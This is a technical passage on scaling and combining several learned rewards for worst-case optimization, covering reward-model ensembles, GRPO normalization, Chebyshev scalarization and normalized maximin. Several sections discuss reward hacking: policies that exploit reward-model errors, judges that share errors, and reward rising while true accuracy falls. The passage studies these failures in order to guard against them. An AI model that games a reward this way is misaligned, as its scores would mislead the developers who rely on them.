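Developers who train an AI system on several learned rewards also need a common scale for them, but they rarely use the Pareto range. Some choose a zero point for each reward and keep the unit that came out of reward model training. Others divide by the spread of the available scores. Higher rewards are better, so after a sign change the lowest reward corresponds to the largest shortfall.

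### A zero point for cautious planning

The question of scale arose in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which plans routes for a simulated robot. A designer writes a reward function for maps with grass, dirt and targets, but the robot later encounters lava, which the designer forgot. The method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and infers a probability distribution over reward functions. It then samples from this distribution and picks the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest.

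An appendix explains that this choice depends on where each reward function has its zero, whereas a choice based on average reward does not. Suppose the robot has two possible actions, and each reward function is a weighted sum of an action's features. Shifting the features so that the second action's are all zero makes every reward function give that action a reward of 0. The robot then takes the first action only if no sampled reward function prefers the second. Shifting them so that the first action's are all zero gives the first action the same advantage.

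Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three zero points. The first sets the reward of the starting state to zero, so the robot tends to stay put when the reward functions disagree strongly. The second assigns zero reward to the average features of the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment. The third subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all possible routes.

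That logarithm is close to an ideal value. With N routes, it exceeds the highest reward by at most log N. But the excess depends on the reward function. With 1,000 routes, it is almost zero if one route is far better than the rest, but 6.9 if all routes have the same reward. Every route then has a shortfall of 6.9 under that function, so smaller shortfalls under the other functions don't affect the worst case.

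In their initial comparison, the training behavior was the best zero point, ahead of a rough version of the ideal point, though the test used only a toy environment with approximate inference. They attribute the result to the training and test maps being similar, and expect the best choice to depend on the situation. They did not rescale the units, so a sampled reward function with weights twice as large has shortfalls twice as large and determines the minimum more often. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), also mentions baseline features as a reference point for cautious planning.

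### Ensembles of reward models

Most reward models for language models learn from pairs of responses that people have compared. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer one response to another with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first response's reward minus the second's. A difference of 1 therefore means a 73% chance that people prefer the first response. This fixes the unit of reward but not its zero, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

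Adding a constant to one reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how an average of several models ranks the responses, because it shifts every response's average equally. But it can change which response has the highest minimum. Suppose one model gives responses A and B rewards of 3 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 2. The lowest rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. If the second model's rewards were 5 higher, the lowest rewards would be 3 for A and 1 for B, so A would win.

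Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, took the minimum over five reward models without describing any step to align their zeros. The models were trained on the same data and differed only in random seed, which probably kept their zeros similar.

One test was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final true score by about 30% without label noise and 75% with it, compared with the average single reward model. Averaging the ensemble's scores did almost as well as taking their minimum, so most of this gain came from having an ensemble. With noisy labels, responses chosen by the average beat those of single models 57.8% of the time, and responses chosen by the minimum beat them 58.3% of the time. The minimum had a clearer advantage in reinforcement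 learning with the smallest reward models, where it won 57.9% of the time and the average won 50.8%, although both figures varied by more than three points across the single models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that a minimum or median across reward models is meaningless if each model has its own arbitrary constant. To address this, they add a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two rewards in every training pair. This pulls the zero toward the average reward of the two responses that people compared. In principle, it does not change the unit, because the penalty applies to the rewards' sum, not their difference.

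The table shows how often the best of n responses beat a response sampled without this selection, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble has five members pretrained with different random seeds.

| Scoring method | Summaries, 220M parameters | Summaries, 3B parameters | Helpful answers, 220M parameters | Helpful answers, 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.9% |
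| Average of five | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 81.6% |
| Minimum of five | 72.7% | 88.3% | 74.1% | 79.2% |

Taking the minimum reward across an ensemble always beats using a single model but usually loses to taking the average. Eisenstein and colleagues report no test without the penalty that aligns the models' zeros, so it is unclear how much the alignment helped, or whether a better scale would have made the minimum match the average. They also found errors that no scale could fix. For example, ensembles trained for helpfulness wrote about half of their answers as lists, because all the members rated lists too highly.

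According to *UMM-RM* (2025), researchers later looked for more efficient or more diverse ensembles, for example by sharing most of the network between members or by averaging their parameters. Averaging parameters produces a single reward model, so choosing among responses to one prompt no longer requires comparing the zero points of different models.

### Rewards for different people and goals

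The members of such an ensemble all estimate the same preferences, whereas *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) applies the minimum to rewards that represent different groups of people. The method alternates between assigning users to groups and fitting a reward model to each group. Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that reward.

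The algorithm compares the learned rewards directly, without first setting a common zero or unit. If one group's reward model happens to have a much lower additive constant, that group always counts as the worst off, and training optimizes only for it. The units can also differ between groups, because under the Bradley-Terry model they reflect how consistently a group judges, which need not match how much it cares. A comparison on which 99% of a group agree gives a reward difference of 4.6, while 75% agreement gives 1.1.

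In the larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the results on 50 prompts. On one dataset, the method won 57.5% of comparisons with the original model by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A single reward model trained on equal numbers of users from both groups achieved 56% and 52%. With 50 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The method's similar win rates for the two groups suggest that the arbitrary constants did no serious harm here. *MPO* (2025) identifies unstable training and heavy computation as practical limits of the approach.

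Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose their zero points deliberately. They call a response good on some property if people would prefer it to a reference response, and replace each reward r with:

log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))))

The reward of the reference response is r_ref. The transformed reward is close to r − r_ref when a response is far below the reference, and levels off at 0 above it. Raising r from r_ref − 3 to r_ref increases the transformed reward by 2.36, but raising it another 3 adds only 0.64. The method then sums the transformed rewards across properties. If the judgments on different properties are independent, this sum is the log probability that a response is good on every property.

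The result is softer than a minimum but, like a minimum, penalizes lopsided responses. For example, one response might have a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, while another has 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but the transformed sum is higher for the first response, which has an 81% chance of being good on both properties, compared with 45% for the second.

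The reference values work much like weights, since a lower reference makes a reward level off earlier and shifts optimization toward the other rewards. When optimizing harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues set the reference to the reward of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they used the 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's responses. Computing this percentile for every prompt would take many samples, so they trained two small models to predict the mean and standard deviation and assumed a normal distribution. When they combined the two rewards in best-of-n sampling, they used the median for both. In reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because a weighted sum had worked best with slightly more weight on helpfulness.

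They also tested the parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference without taking the logarithm made no difference, as expected, because it only shifts the rewards for each prompt by a constant. Applying the logarithm with every reference fixed at zero gave worse results than using the raw reward, so the zero point matters once the transformation is nonlinear. But this test used only the helpfulness reward and didn't vary the unit, so it doesn't show what happens when the zeros of two rewards are misaligned or when the unit changes.

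The combined method beat the best weighted sum in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, as measured by the share of responses above the starting model's median on both properties. This measure especially suits the best-of-n version, which uses the same medians as its references.

### Chebyshev functions in machine learning

The Chebyshev function has sharp corners where a different objective becomes the worst, which makes it awkward for methods that follow a gradient. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. In the notation used earlier, with a_i as the ideal value, it minimizes:

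μ log Σ exp(w_i (f_i(x) − a_i) / μ)

The parameter μ controls the smoothness. With m objectives, the result exceeds the largest weighted shortfall by at most μ log m, so it approaches the ordinary Chebyshev function as μ shrinks. The formula uses ideal values but no nadir values, so the weights have to correct for differences in units. The effect of μ also depends on the units. A value of 0.1 smooths noticeably when shortfalls range from 0 to 1, but hardly at all when they run to thousands of dollars.

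Smoothing also reduces the error caused by a wrong ideal point. On the curve √f1 + √f2 = 1 with both weights equal to 1, the correct solution is (0.25, 0.25) for any μ. If the second ideal value is 0.5 too low and the unit stays correct, the ordinary Chebyshev function gives (0.56, 0.06). Smoothing with μ = 0.1 gives (0.50, 0.09), and μ = 0.5 gives (0.39, 0.14). A very large μ would remove the error almost entirely, but only because the function then behaves like a weighted sum, which can't reach solutions in the nonconvex parts of a front.

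*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists Chebyshev functions and their variants among the standard ways to combine rewards for language models, along with weighted sums and weights that change during training.

In reinforcement learning, the ideal values are usually unknown at the start, so algorithms estimate them as they learn. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) examines a version of Q-learning that estimates each action's long-term value separately for every objective. The algorithm chooses actions with a Chebyshev function whose utopian point combines the best value of each objective with a small constant. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take the user's preferences as an input, also uses a moving estimate of the ideal point. Among the scalarizations tested in that benchmark, the smooth Chebyshev function gave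 the most robust hypervolume on strongly nonconvex fronts.

These estimates provide a zero point but no unit. They also have the noise problem described earlier, because returns in reinforcement learning often depend on chance.

*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) comes closest to scaling by the ideal and nadir points. It keeps the lowest and highest return of each objective that training has produced so far and rescales returns with:

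(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The method then measures shortfalls from a fixed value slightly above 1, which acts as a utopian point. With equal weights, the margin above 1 does not affect the choice, just as a common offset did not in evolutionary algorithms.

But the lowest return so far estimates the feasible-worst value, not the nadir value, because a policy early in training can be far worse than anything on the Pareto front. Suppose returns on the front run from 0 to 1 for both objectives and the trade-off between them is a straight line. If an untrained policy scored −9 on the second objective, that objective's estimated range becomes 10. With equal weights and little smoothing, the chosen policy then falls short of the ideal by 0.09 on the first objective and 0.91 on the second, the same result as in the earlier example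 of a tenfold nadir error. Further training does not correct this, because a running minimum never rises.

*DPRM* (2026), a paper on models that generate discrete sequences, fixes the scale in advance instead of estimating it. Users convert each property of a sample to a benefit between 0 and 1, and a smooth Chebyshev function measures the shortfall from 1. The method also adds a small multiple of the weighted average, much like the augmented Chebyshev function.

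A fixed scale can't drift during training, but a benefit of 1 may be unattainable. Suppose the first property can reach 1 and the second only 0.6, again with a linear trade-off. With equal weights, the optimum of the ordinary Chebyshev function gives both properties a benefit of 0.375. That is 63% of the second property's maximum but only 38% of the first's.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

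Many recent language-model methods build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and scores them. It normalizes each response's reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It uses the result, called the advantage, to set how strongly to reinforce that response. If there are several rewards, GRPO normally adds them before normalizing.

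*GDPO* (Liu et al., 2026) shows that adding rewards before normalizing them can erase differences between them. Suppose two responses to one prompt have totals of 0 and 1, because the second satisfies one of two criteria. For another prompt, the totals are 0 and 2, because the second response satisfies both. Normalizing the totals within each prompt gives advantages of −1 and 1 in both cases, so satisfying both criteria earns no more than satisfying one. *SAW* (2026) calls this reward collapse.

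GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. In the example, the advantages become −1 and 1 for the first prompt and −2 and 2 for the second. GDPO then normalizes these totals across the whole batch so that they don't grow as developers add rewards. Liu and colleagues count the distinct advantage values that GDPO, GRPO, and GRPO without the division produce, and conclude that separate normalization preserves more information.

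Other methods normalize rewards for similar reasons. *MO-GRPO* (2025) does so to keep differences in scale from unbalancing the rewards. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses GDPO to optimize molecules for several properties and adds a small constant to each standard deviation.

Subtracting the group mean is harmless in all of these sums, because it shifts every response in the group equally. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes how much weight each reward gets. Suppose a group has 16 responses and a reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If eight responses succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.24 and that success has an advantage of 3.9. Rare successes therefore get much more weight, whether or not the criterion is important.

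The weights also change as the model improves. When the success rate rises from 8 in 16 to 15 in 16, the standard deviation falls by about half, which roughly doubles the weight of each point of reward. At 16 in 16, all the responses earn the same reward, so it stops contributing. Such changes are likely in practice, since rewards improve at different speeds. *SAW* reports that when GRPO trained a model to use tools with equal weights, the correctness reward leveled off quickly while the format reward was still changing.

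Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. If a reward model scores all the responses to a prompt between 0.500 and 0.502, the division makes these differences as influential as if the scores ranged from 0 to 1. A nearly zero Pareto range causes the same problem, and in both cases a constant in the denominator limits it only if the constant is the right size for the reward.

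GDPO still adds the normalized rewards, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues against any weighted sum of rewards, citing sensitivity to scale, poor calibration between rewards, and conflicting gradients.

### How these scales differ from the Pareto range

Normalizing with the true ideal and nadir points, which Tanabe calls perfect normalization, gives the same result however often a model produces bad responses, because these points describe the limits of the Pareto front. Means, standard deviations and quantiles instead describe the responses that a particular model produces.

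Suppose two reward models score four responses: A (10, 0), B (7, 5), C (4, 7) and D (0, 10). All four are Pareto-optimal, and each reward ranges from 0 to 10. A fifth response, E, scores (−20, 6). C is better than E on both rewards, so nobody should choose E. The table shows which response has the highest minimum on each scale, with and without E.

| Zero point and unit | Choice without E | Choice with E |
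|---|---|---|
| Nadir value, Pareto range | B | B |
| Lowest observed value, observed range | B | C |
| Mean, standard deviation | B | C |
| Median, original unit | B | C |
| Fixed reference response scoring (3, 3), original unit | B | B |

E lowers the mean, the median and the lowest value of the first reward, so the other responses score higher relative to them. The minimum then depends more on the second reward, and C wins. The Pareto range avoids this only because E is dominated. An extreme Pareto-optimal response would stretch that range too, as in the earlier example with five solutions.

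E also has no effect on a fixed reference response, but the choice then depends on which reference is used. With a reference scoring (1, 4), C would win even without E. The reference plays the same role as the disagreement point in bargaining theory. It sets only the zero point, so the developer must still decide how much a unit of one reward is worth in terms of another.

None of these methods estimates a nadir point over a set of reward hypotheses, and no published study seems to do so. One may exist under another name, since researchers in several fields work on combining rewards and use different terms.

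## Which lessons carry over to worst-case optimization over reward hypotheses?

With reward hypotheses, the solutions are policies, or rules for how an AI system acts. As before, M_j is the best reward attainable under hypothesis j, and m_j is the worst among Pareto-optimal policies. Normalized maximin chooses the policy whose lowest value of (R_j − m_j) / (M_j − m_j) is highest. This is Chebyshev scalarization with the signs reversed, because higher rewards are better. Any result that used only the arithmetic therefore still holds, but results that relied on exact evaluations or on what the objectives mean may not.

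### Lessons that follow from the mathematics

The estimated range of a hypothesis still acts as a hidden weight on it, and the nadir point still depends on every policy and every hypothesis on the list. Suppose there are two hypotheses and five policies with rewards P (100, 0), Q (90, 40), T (50, 80), V (30, 95) and U (0, 100). All five are Pareto-optimal, and normalized maximin chooses T, whose lower normalized reward is 0.50. Adding a policy W (−900, 101), which is ruinous under hypothesis 1 but Pareto-optimal because it is the best by one point under hypothesis 2, stretches the range of hypothesis 1 from 100 to 1,000. T's normalized rewards become 0.95 and 0.79, V's become 0.93 and 0.94, and normalized maximin now chooses V. V is still 70 points below the best reward under hypothesis 1, but that is only 7% of the new range. If W scored −9,900 under hypothesis 1, normalized maximin would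 choose U, the worst of the original five under that hypothesis.

If W scored 99 under hypothesis 2 instead of 101, U would dominate it and both ranges would stay at 100. But a third hypothesis that ranked W above U would make W Pareto-optimal again. A single far-fetched hypothesis, even one with almost no weight, can therefore make serious losses under another hypothesis look small.

Zheng and Wang's limit on trade-offs in boundary decomposition helps here. On the stretched scales, moving from U to W loses about 91 times as much as it gains, so a limit of 10, for example, excludes W from the nadir estimate and T wins again.

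The warning about payoff tables also carries over to small decision problems with known dynamics. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These descriptions form a convex polytope, and the expected reward is a linear function on it. Finding the nadir point is then the kind of linear problem that Isermann and Steuer studied. Their payoff tables were usually wrong with five or more objectives, but they used random coefficients, so how often a table would fail on reward hypotheses is unknown.

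The same fact removes one reason for using Chebyshev scalarization. A weighted sum can't reach solutions in the non-convex parts of a front, but the front has no such parts if the system may randomize between policies. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximizes some weighted sum of the rewards. The remaining reason is to do acceptably under every hypothesis. In the example, using Q 37.5% of the time and T the rest gives an expected reward of 65 under both hypotheses, whereas T alone gives 50 under the hypothesis where it does worse.

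### The ideal point stops being the easy part

He and colleagues say the ideal point is much easier to estimate than the nadir point. That is still true if a reward hypothesis is an exact formula, because M_j is then the formula's maximum. But a reward model is usually a learned approximation, for instance of what one group of people wants. Finding M_j then means searching for the policy with the highest score under the model, and that score may be high because of the model's mistakes.

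Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimizing an imperfect reward ends up lowering the true reward. They drew pairs of random reward functions in small artificial environments, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and trained on mixtures of the two. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimization continued. That percentage depends on the environments and mixtures they chose, so it can't be applied to language models, but the experiments do show that the problem can arise without anyone designing a reward to fail.

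Such a mistake can change which policy the system chooses, even if the system never uses the policy that exploits it. Suppose the search for the best policy under hypothesis 2 finds Z, which scores (10, 400), but an accurate model would have given it only 20 on hypothesis 2. Q and several others would beat Z on both hypotheses if it were scored correctly, but the error makes Z Pareto-optimal. Z then dominates U, and the Pareto ranges become 90 and 400.

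| Policy | Normalized rewards without Z | Lowest | Normalized rewards with Z | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (100, 0) | 1.00 and 0 | 0 | 1.00 and 0 | 0 |
| Q (90, 40) | 0.90 and 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.89 and 0.10 | 0.10 |
| T (50, 80) | 0.50 and 0.80 | **0.50** | 0.44 and 0.20 | 0.20 |
| V (30, 95) | 0.30 and 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.22 and 0.24 | **0.22** |
| U (0, 100) | 0 and 1.00 | 0 | −0.11 and 0.25 | −0.11 |
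| Z (10, 400) | – | – | 0 and 1.00 | 0 |

The choice moves from T to V, towards the flawed hypothesis. Every ordinary policy now looks far from the best under hypothesis 2, so the minimum mostly depends on that hypothesis. W also moved the choice to V, but by making losses under hypothesis 1 look small. Only a large error in Z's score changes the choice here, since T remains the choice until that score exceeds 360.

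The result is worse if the system may randomize. All the other policies then lie below the line between P and Z, and the balanced choice is to use P and Z half the time each. Under the model, the expected rewards are 55 and 200, but with Z's correct score the second would be 10.

A trade-off limit doesn't help against Z, because moving from V to Z appears to gain 305 points under hypothesis 2 while losing only 20 under hypothesis 1.

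Averaging several models for each hypothesis helps only if they make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyzes a system that generates K responses and returns the one with the highest average score from several judges. If the judges' errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log K) plus any constant offset for the prompt, where v bounds the variance of the average error. If √v is 0.1 of the range, √(2v log K) is 0.30 of the range for 100 responses and 0.43 for 10,000. A rare but huge error like Z's violates the tail assumption.

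More judges add little when their errors are correlated. With J judges and an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.5, a hundred judges are equivalent to just under two independent ones. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Raising a response's true quality by some amount and lowering every judge's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged, so a response that every judge overrates can get the same scores as a better one. Telling them apart requires an outside measure of quality, such as a program that verifies answers.

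Experiments with language models show shared errors of this kind. Eisenstein and colleagues found that responses roughly doubled in length when they trained a model against an ensemble whose members all rewarded longer text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators made the training reward smoother, but with enough training, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell while the reward kept rising.

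### Staying close to a reference policy

A common safeguard is to limit how far the trained policy may move from a reference policy, such as the language model before reward training. If the limit excludes Z, U returns to the front, both ranges return to 100, and normalized maximin chooses T again. The limit also has to apply to the runs that estimate the ideal point. If the developer estimates the ranges without it and restricts only the final choice, M_2 is still 400 and normalized maximin still chooses V.

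The usual measure of distance, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, constrains a policy only weakly when the policy can randomize. A policy that always does something the reference does with probability p has a KL divergence of ln(1/p). Suppose the reference acts like T once in 100 times, like P equally often, and like Z once in a million. Always acting like T then has a divergence of 4.6 and always acting like Z has 13.8, so a limit of 10 excludes the second policy. But acting like Z half the time and like P the other half has a divergence of 8.5, which is within the limit. The chi-squared divergence, which squares the policy's probabilities before dividing them by the reference's, is much stricter. Its square root is about 10 for always acting like T and 500 for the half-and-half policy.

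Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a penalty based on this measure from a maximin problem. Their hypotheses are all the reward functions that have a given correlation r with a known proxy reward on the behavior of the reference policy. Every hypothesis has the same mean and the same standard deviation on that behavior. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the lowest expected reward of a policy is:

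r × E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[proxy]²)

Here E[proxy] is the policy's expected proxy reward on the same standardized scale, and χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. Liu and colleagues point out that changing the mean or standard deviation doesn't affect which policy is best, but this is true only because all the hypotheses share the same mean and standard deviation.

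Hypotheses in this set can give any reward to actions that the reference never takes, so the worst case for such actions is arbitrarily bad and the method avoids them. Scaling by the Pareto range would undermine this caution, which many people want from a worst-case rule, because it counts a missed gain as a loss. Suppose two hypotheses agree that an ordinary policy earns 1, but an untried action earns 1,000 under the first and −1,000 under the second. After normalization, the ordinary policy scores 0 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, and the untried action scores 1 and 0. If the system may randomize, normalized maximin takes the untried action half the time, at an expected reward of about −500 under the second hypothesis, whereas maximin on the raw rewards never takes it.

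In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' method achieved better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that penalizes distance from the reference but relies on a single proxy. In two of the environments, they also sampled 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlation levels, and their method had the highest average and lowest variance across a wide range of them. This is decent evidence for a scale based on a reference policy, though they did not compare it with Pareto ranges. They had to choose r by searching over several values, because there is no principled way to set it.

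Any such limit based on distance can also exclude good policies, because it can't distinguish a mistaken high score from a correct one. If T were as rare as Z under the reference policy, the limit would exclude both, and normalized maximin would choose Q, with a lower score of 0.40. If Z's score of 400 were correct, the limit would exclude by far the best policy under hypothesis 2.

Penalizing distance from a reference policy has a similar drawback. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a KL penalty makes the resulting policy strictly suboptimal whenever the reference sometimes takes inferior actions. For example, suppose the reference chooses equally between two actions worth 1 and 0. If the penalty equals the KL divergence, the best policy under the penalized objective takes the better action only 73% of the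 time. Stronger penalties move the policy closer to the reference. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that when the penalty is strong enough, the reference may already be good enough for the penalized objective, without any learning from data.

A tight limit on KL divergence also changes the scale. If the limit is a small number ε, a policy can raise the average reward under hypothesis j above the reference policy's by at most about σ_j√(2ε), where σ_j is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. With two hypotheses whose rewards have correlation ρ, optimizing one raises the other by about ρ times the other's largest possible gain. Each Pareto range is therefore about (1 − ρ)σ_j√(2ε). Only σ_j differs between the two, so dividing by the range is equivalent to dividing by the standard deviation, which can be estimated from reference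 policy samples without searching for the ideal or nadir point. With three or more hypotheses, the correlations can make the ranges differ by more than the standard deviations do.

### Rivals instead of joint concerns

The engineer choosing a footbridge cares about both cost and weight, so a compromise serves both concerns. Reward hypotheses are usually competing alternatives, and perhaps only one is right. T then earns either 50 or 80, depending on which hypothesis is right, so the probabilities matter. If hypothesis 1 has a 70% chance of being right and the rewards share a unit, Q has an expected reward of 75 and T only 59. Maximin ignores those probabilities, which makes sense if nobody can estimate them but can sacrifice a lot of expected reward if somebody can.

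Equal weights are also harder to justify for rival hypotheses, because the width of each range may be important. If the policies differ by 100 points under one hypothesis and by 1 point under another in the same unit, choosing the wrong policy hardly matters if the second is true, yet normalization scales both ranges to 1. Rival hypotheses also differ from objectives such as cost in that evidence can rule them out. Removing a refuted hypothesis can narrow the ranges of those that remain, because some policies may have been Pareto-optimal only when it was included.

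Having many hypotheses raises practical problems. With 200 hypotheses, finding the ideal point alone requires 200 separate optimizations. Boundary decomposition would then have to search over 198 free parameters for each nadir value, whereas Zheng and Wang tested it with at most eight objectives. A serious model error also becomes more likely. If each of 200 models independently had a 1% chance of an error like Z's, there would be an 87% chance that at least one had it. Excluding dominated policies also removes few of the extreme ones, because most policies tend to be Pareto-optimal with so many objectives, as He and colleagues note for multi-objective problems generally.

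A large set of hypotheses is easier to handle if they are all weighted sums of the same few features. For example, two hundred reward functions built from ten features vary in only ten dimensions. Liu and colleagues make this assumption in one version of their method to avoid implausible worst cases, but that version did worse when the true reward used features left out of training.

A range that is correct in training can also be wrong in deployment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that even unlimited comparisons of behavior leave the rewards undetermined for events that are impossible in the training environment. If one of those events is possible in the new environment, its learned reward is essentially arbitrary, and so are any ranges that depend on it. An engineering objective such as the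 cost of a bridge doesn't have this problem.

Finally, Wierzbicki's relaxed view of scales requires someone to adjust the weights, and there may be nobody to do it. A developer can adjust them before deployment, and an ideal value of 400 among policies that otherwise score at most 100 should prompt a closer look at Z. But a system that computes new ranges for every prompt makes many such choices without anyone seeing them.

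### Normalize, or use only the best values?

The main argument for normalizing anyway is that raw rewards may have no common scale. Skalse and colleagues prove that perfectly consistent comparisons never determine a reward function's unit, because doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. Comparisons with random mistakes can determine it, but only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula, such as the Bradley-Terry model. Even then, as *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains, the zero point stays arbitrary. Both ambiguities matter when taking a minimum across several rewards, though not when optimizing a single one.

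Experience with image generators also supports normalizing. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) separately normalizes three kinds of reward, which have different native scales, so that none dominates the sum. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training on a preference score alone reduced faithfulness to the prompt by 1.1%, and training on faithfulness alone reduced the preference score by 2.5%. Training on the sum of the normalized rewards improved both. However, these rewards all matter at once, and both methods divide by a standard deviation, so the results provide little evidence about Pareto ranges or rival hypotheses.

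Anyone who normalizes can at least fix the scale before the search begins. Afrin and Shihab subtract a mean and divide by a scale factor, both estimated on separate calibration data, so a policy like Z found later can't change either number. They warn that converting scores to ranks isn't enough to make different judges comparable.

The alternative is minimax regret, which doesn't use the nadir point. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) defines a policy's regret under a reward function as the reward it loses compared with the best policy for that function. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If that regret is δ, no other policy can do better by more than δ, whichever hypothesis is right. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the same definition when the hypotheses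 may also differ in how actions affect the world.

In Chebyshev terms, minimax regret uses the shortfall from the ideal point but does not divide it by the range. Adding a constant to a reward function therefore has no effect, but changing its unit does. In the example with five policies, minimax regret chooses T, with regrets of 50 and 20. Halving every reward under hypothesis 2 changes the choice to Q, whose regrets become 10 and 30. Regan and Boutilier's hypotheses have a natural common unit because they all describe one user, who narrows the possibilities by answering questions such as whether a particular reward is at least a certain amount. Models trained on different groups of people have no such unit.

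The table compares the choices when the two hypotheses do share a zero and a unit.

| Rule | Five policies | With W (−900, 101) | With Z (10, 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized maximin | T | V | V |
| Minimax regret on raw rewards | T | T | Z |
| Maximin on raw rewards | T | T | T |

Minimax regret is unaffected by W, because W raises the best value under hypothesis 2 by only one point. But it handles Z worse than any of the other rules do. It selects Z, whose score is mistaken, because every other policy appears to lose at least 300 points under hypothesis 2, while Z loses only 90 under hypothesis 1. Not using the nadir point therefore does not protect a rule from an error in the ideal point.

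Maximin on raw rewards is the only one of the three rules that chooses T throughout. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives the usual rationale for taking the lowest reward in an ensemble, which is that one model that doesn't overrate a response is enough to prevent over-optimization. Here hypothesis 1 gives Z a reward of only 10, and without normalization Z can't change how the other policies compare. But this rule requires the hypotheses to share a zero as well as a unit. Adding 50 to every reward under hypothesis 2 changes the rule's choice among the five policies from T to Q. Regan and Boutilier also consider maximin too conservative, because it can penalize a policy for a low reward under a hypothesis where no policy could have done better.
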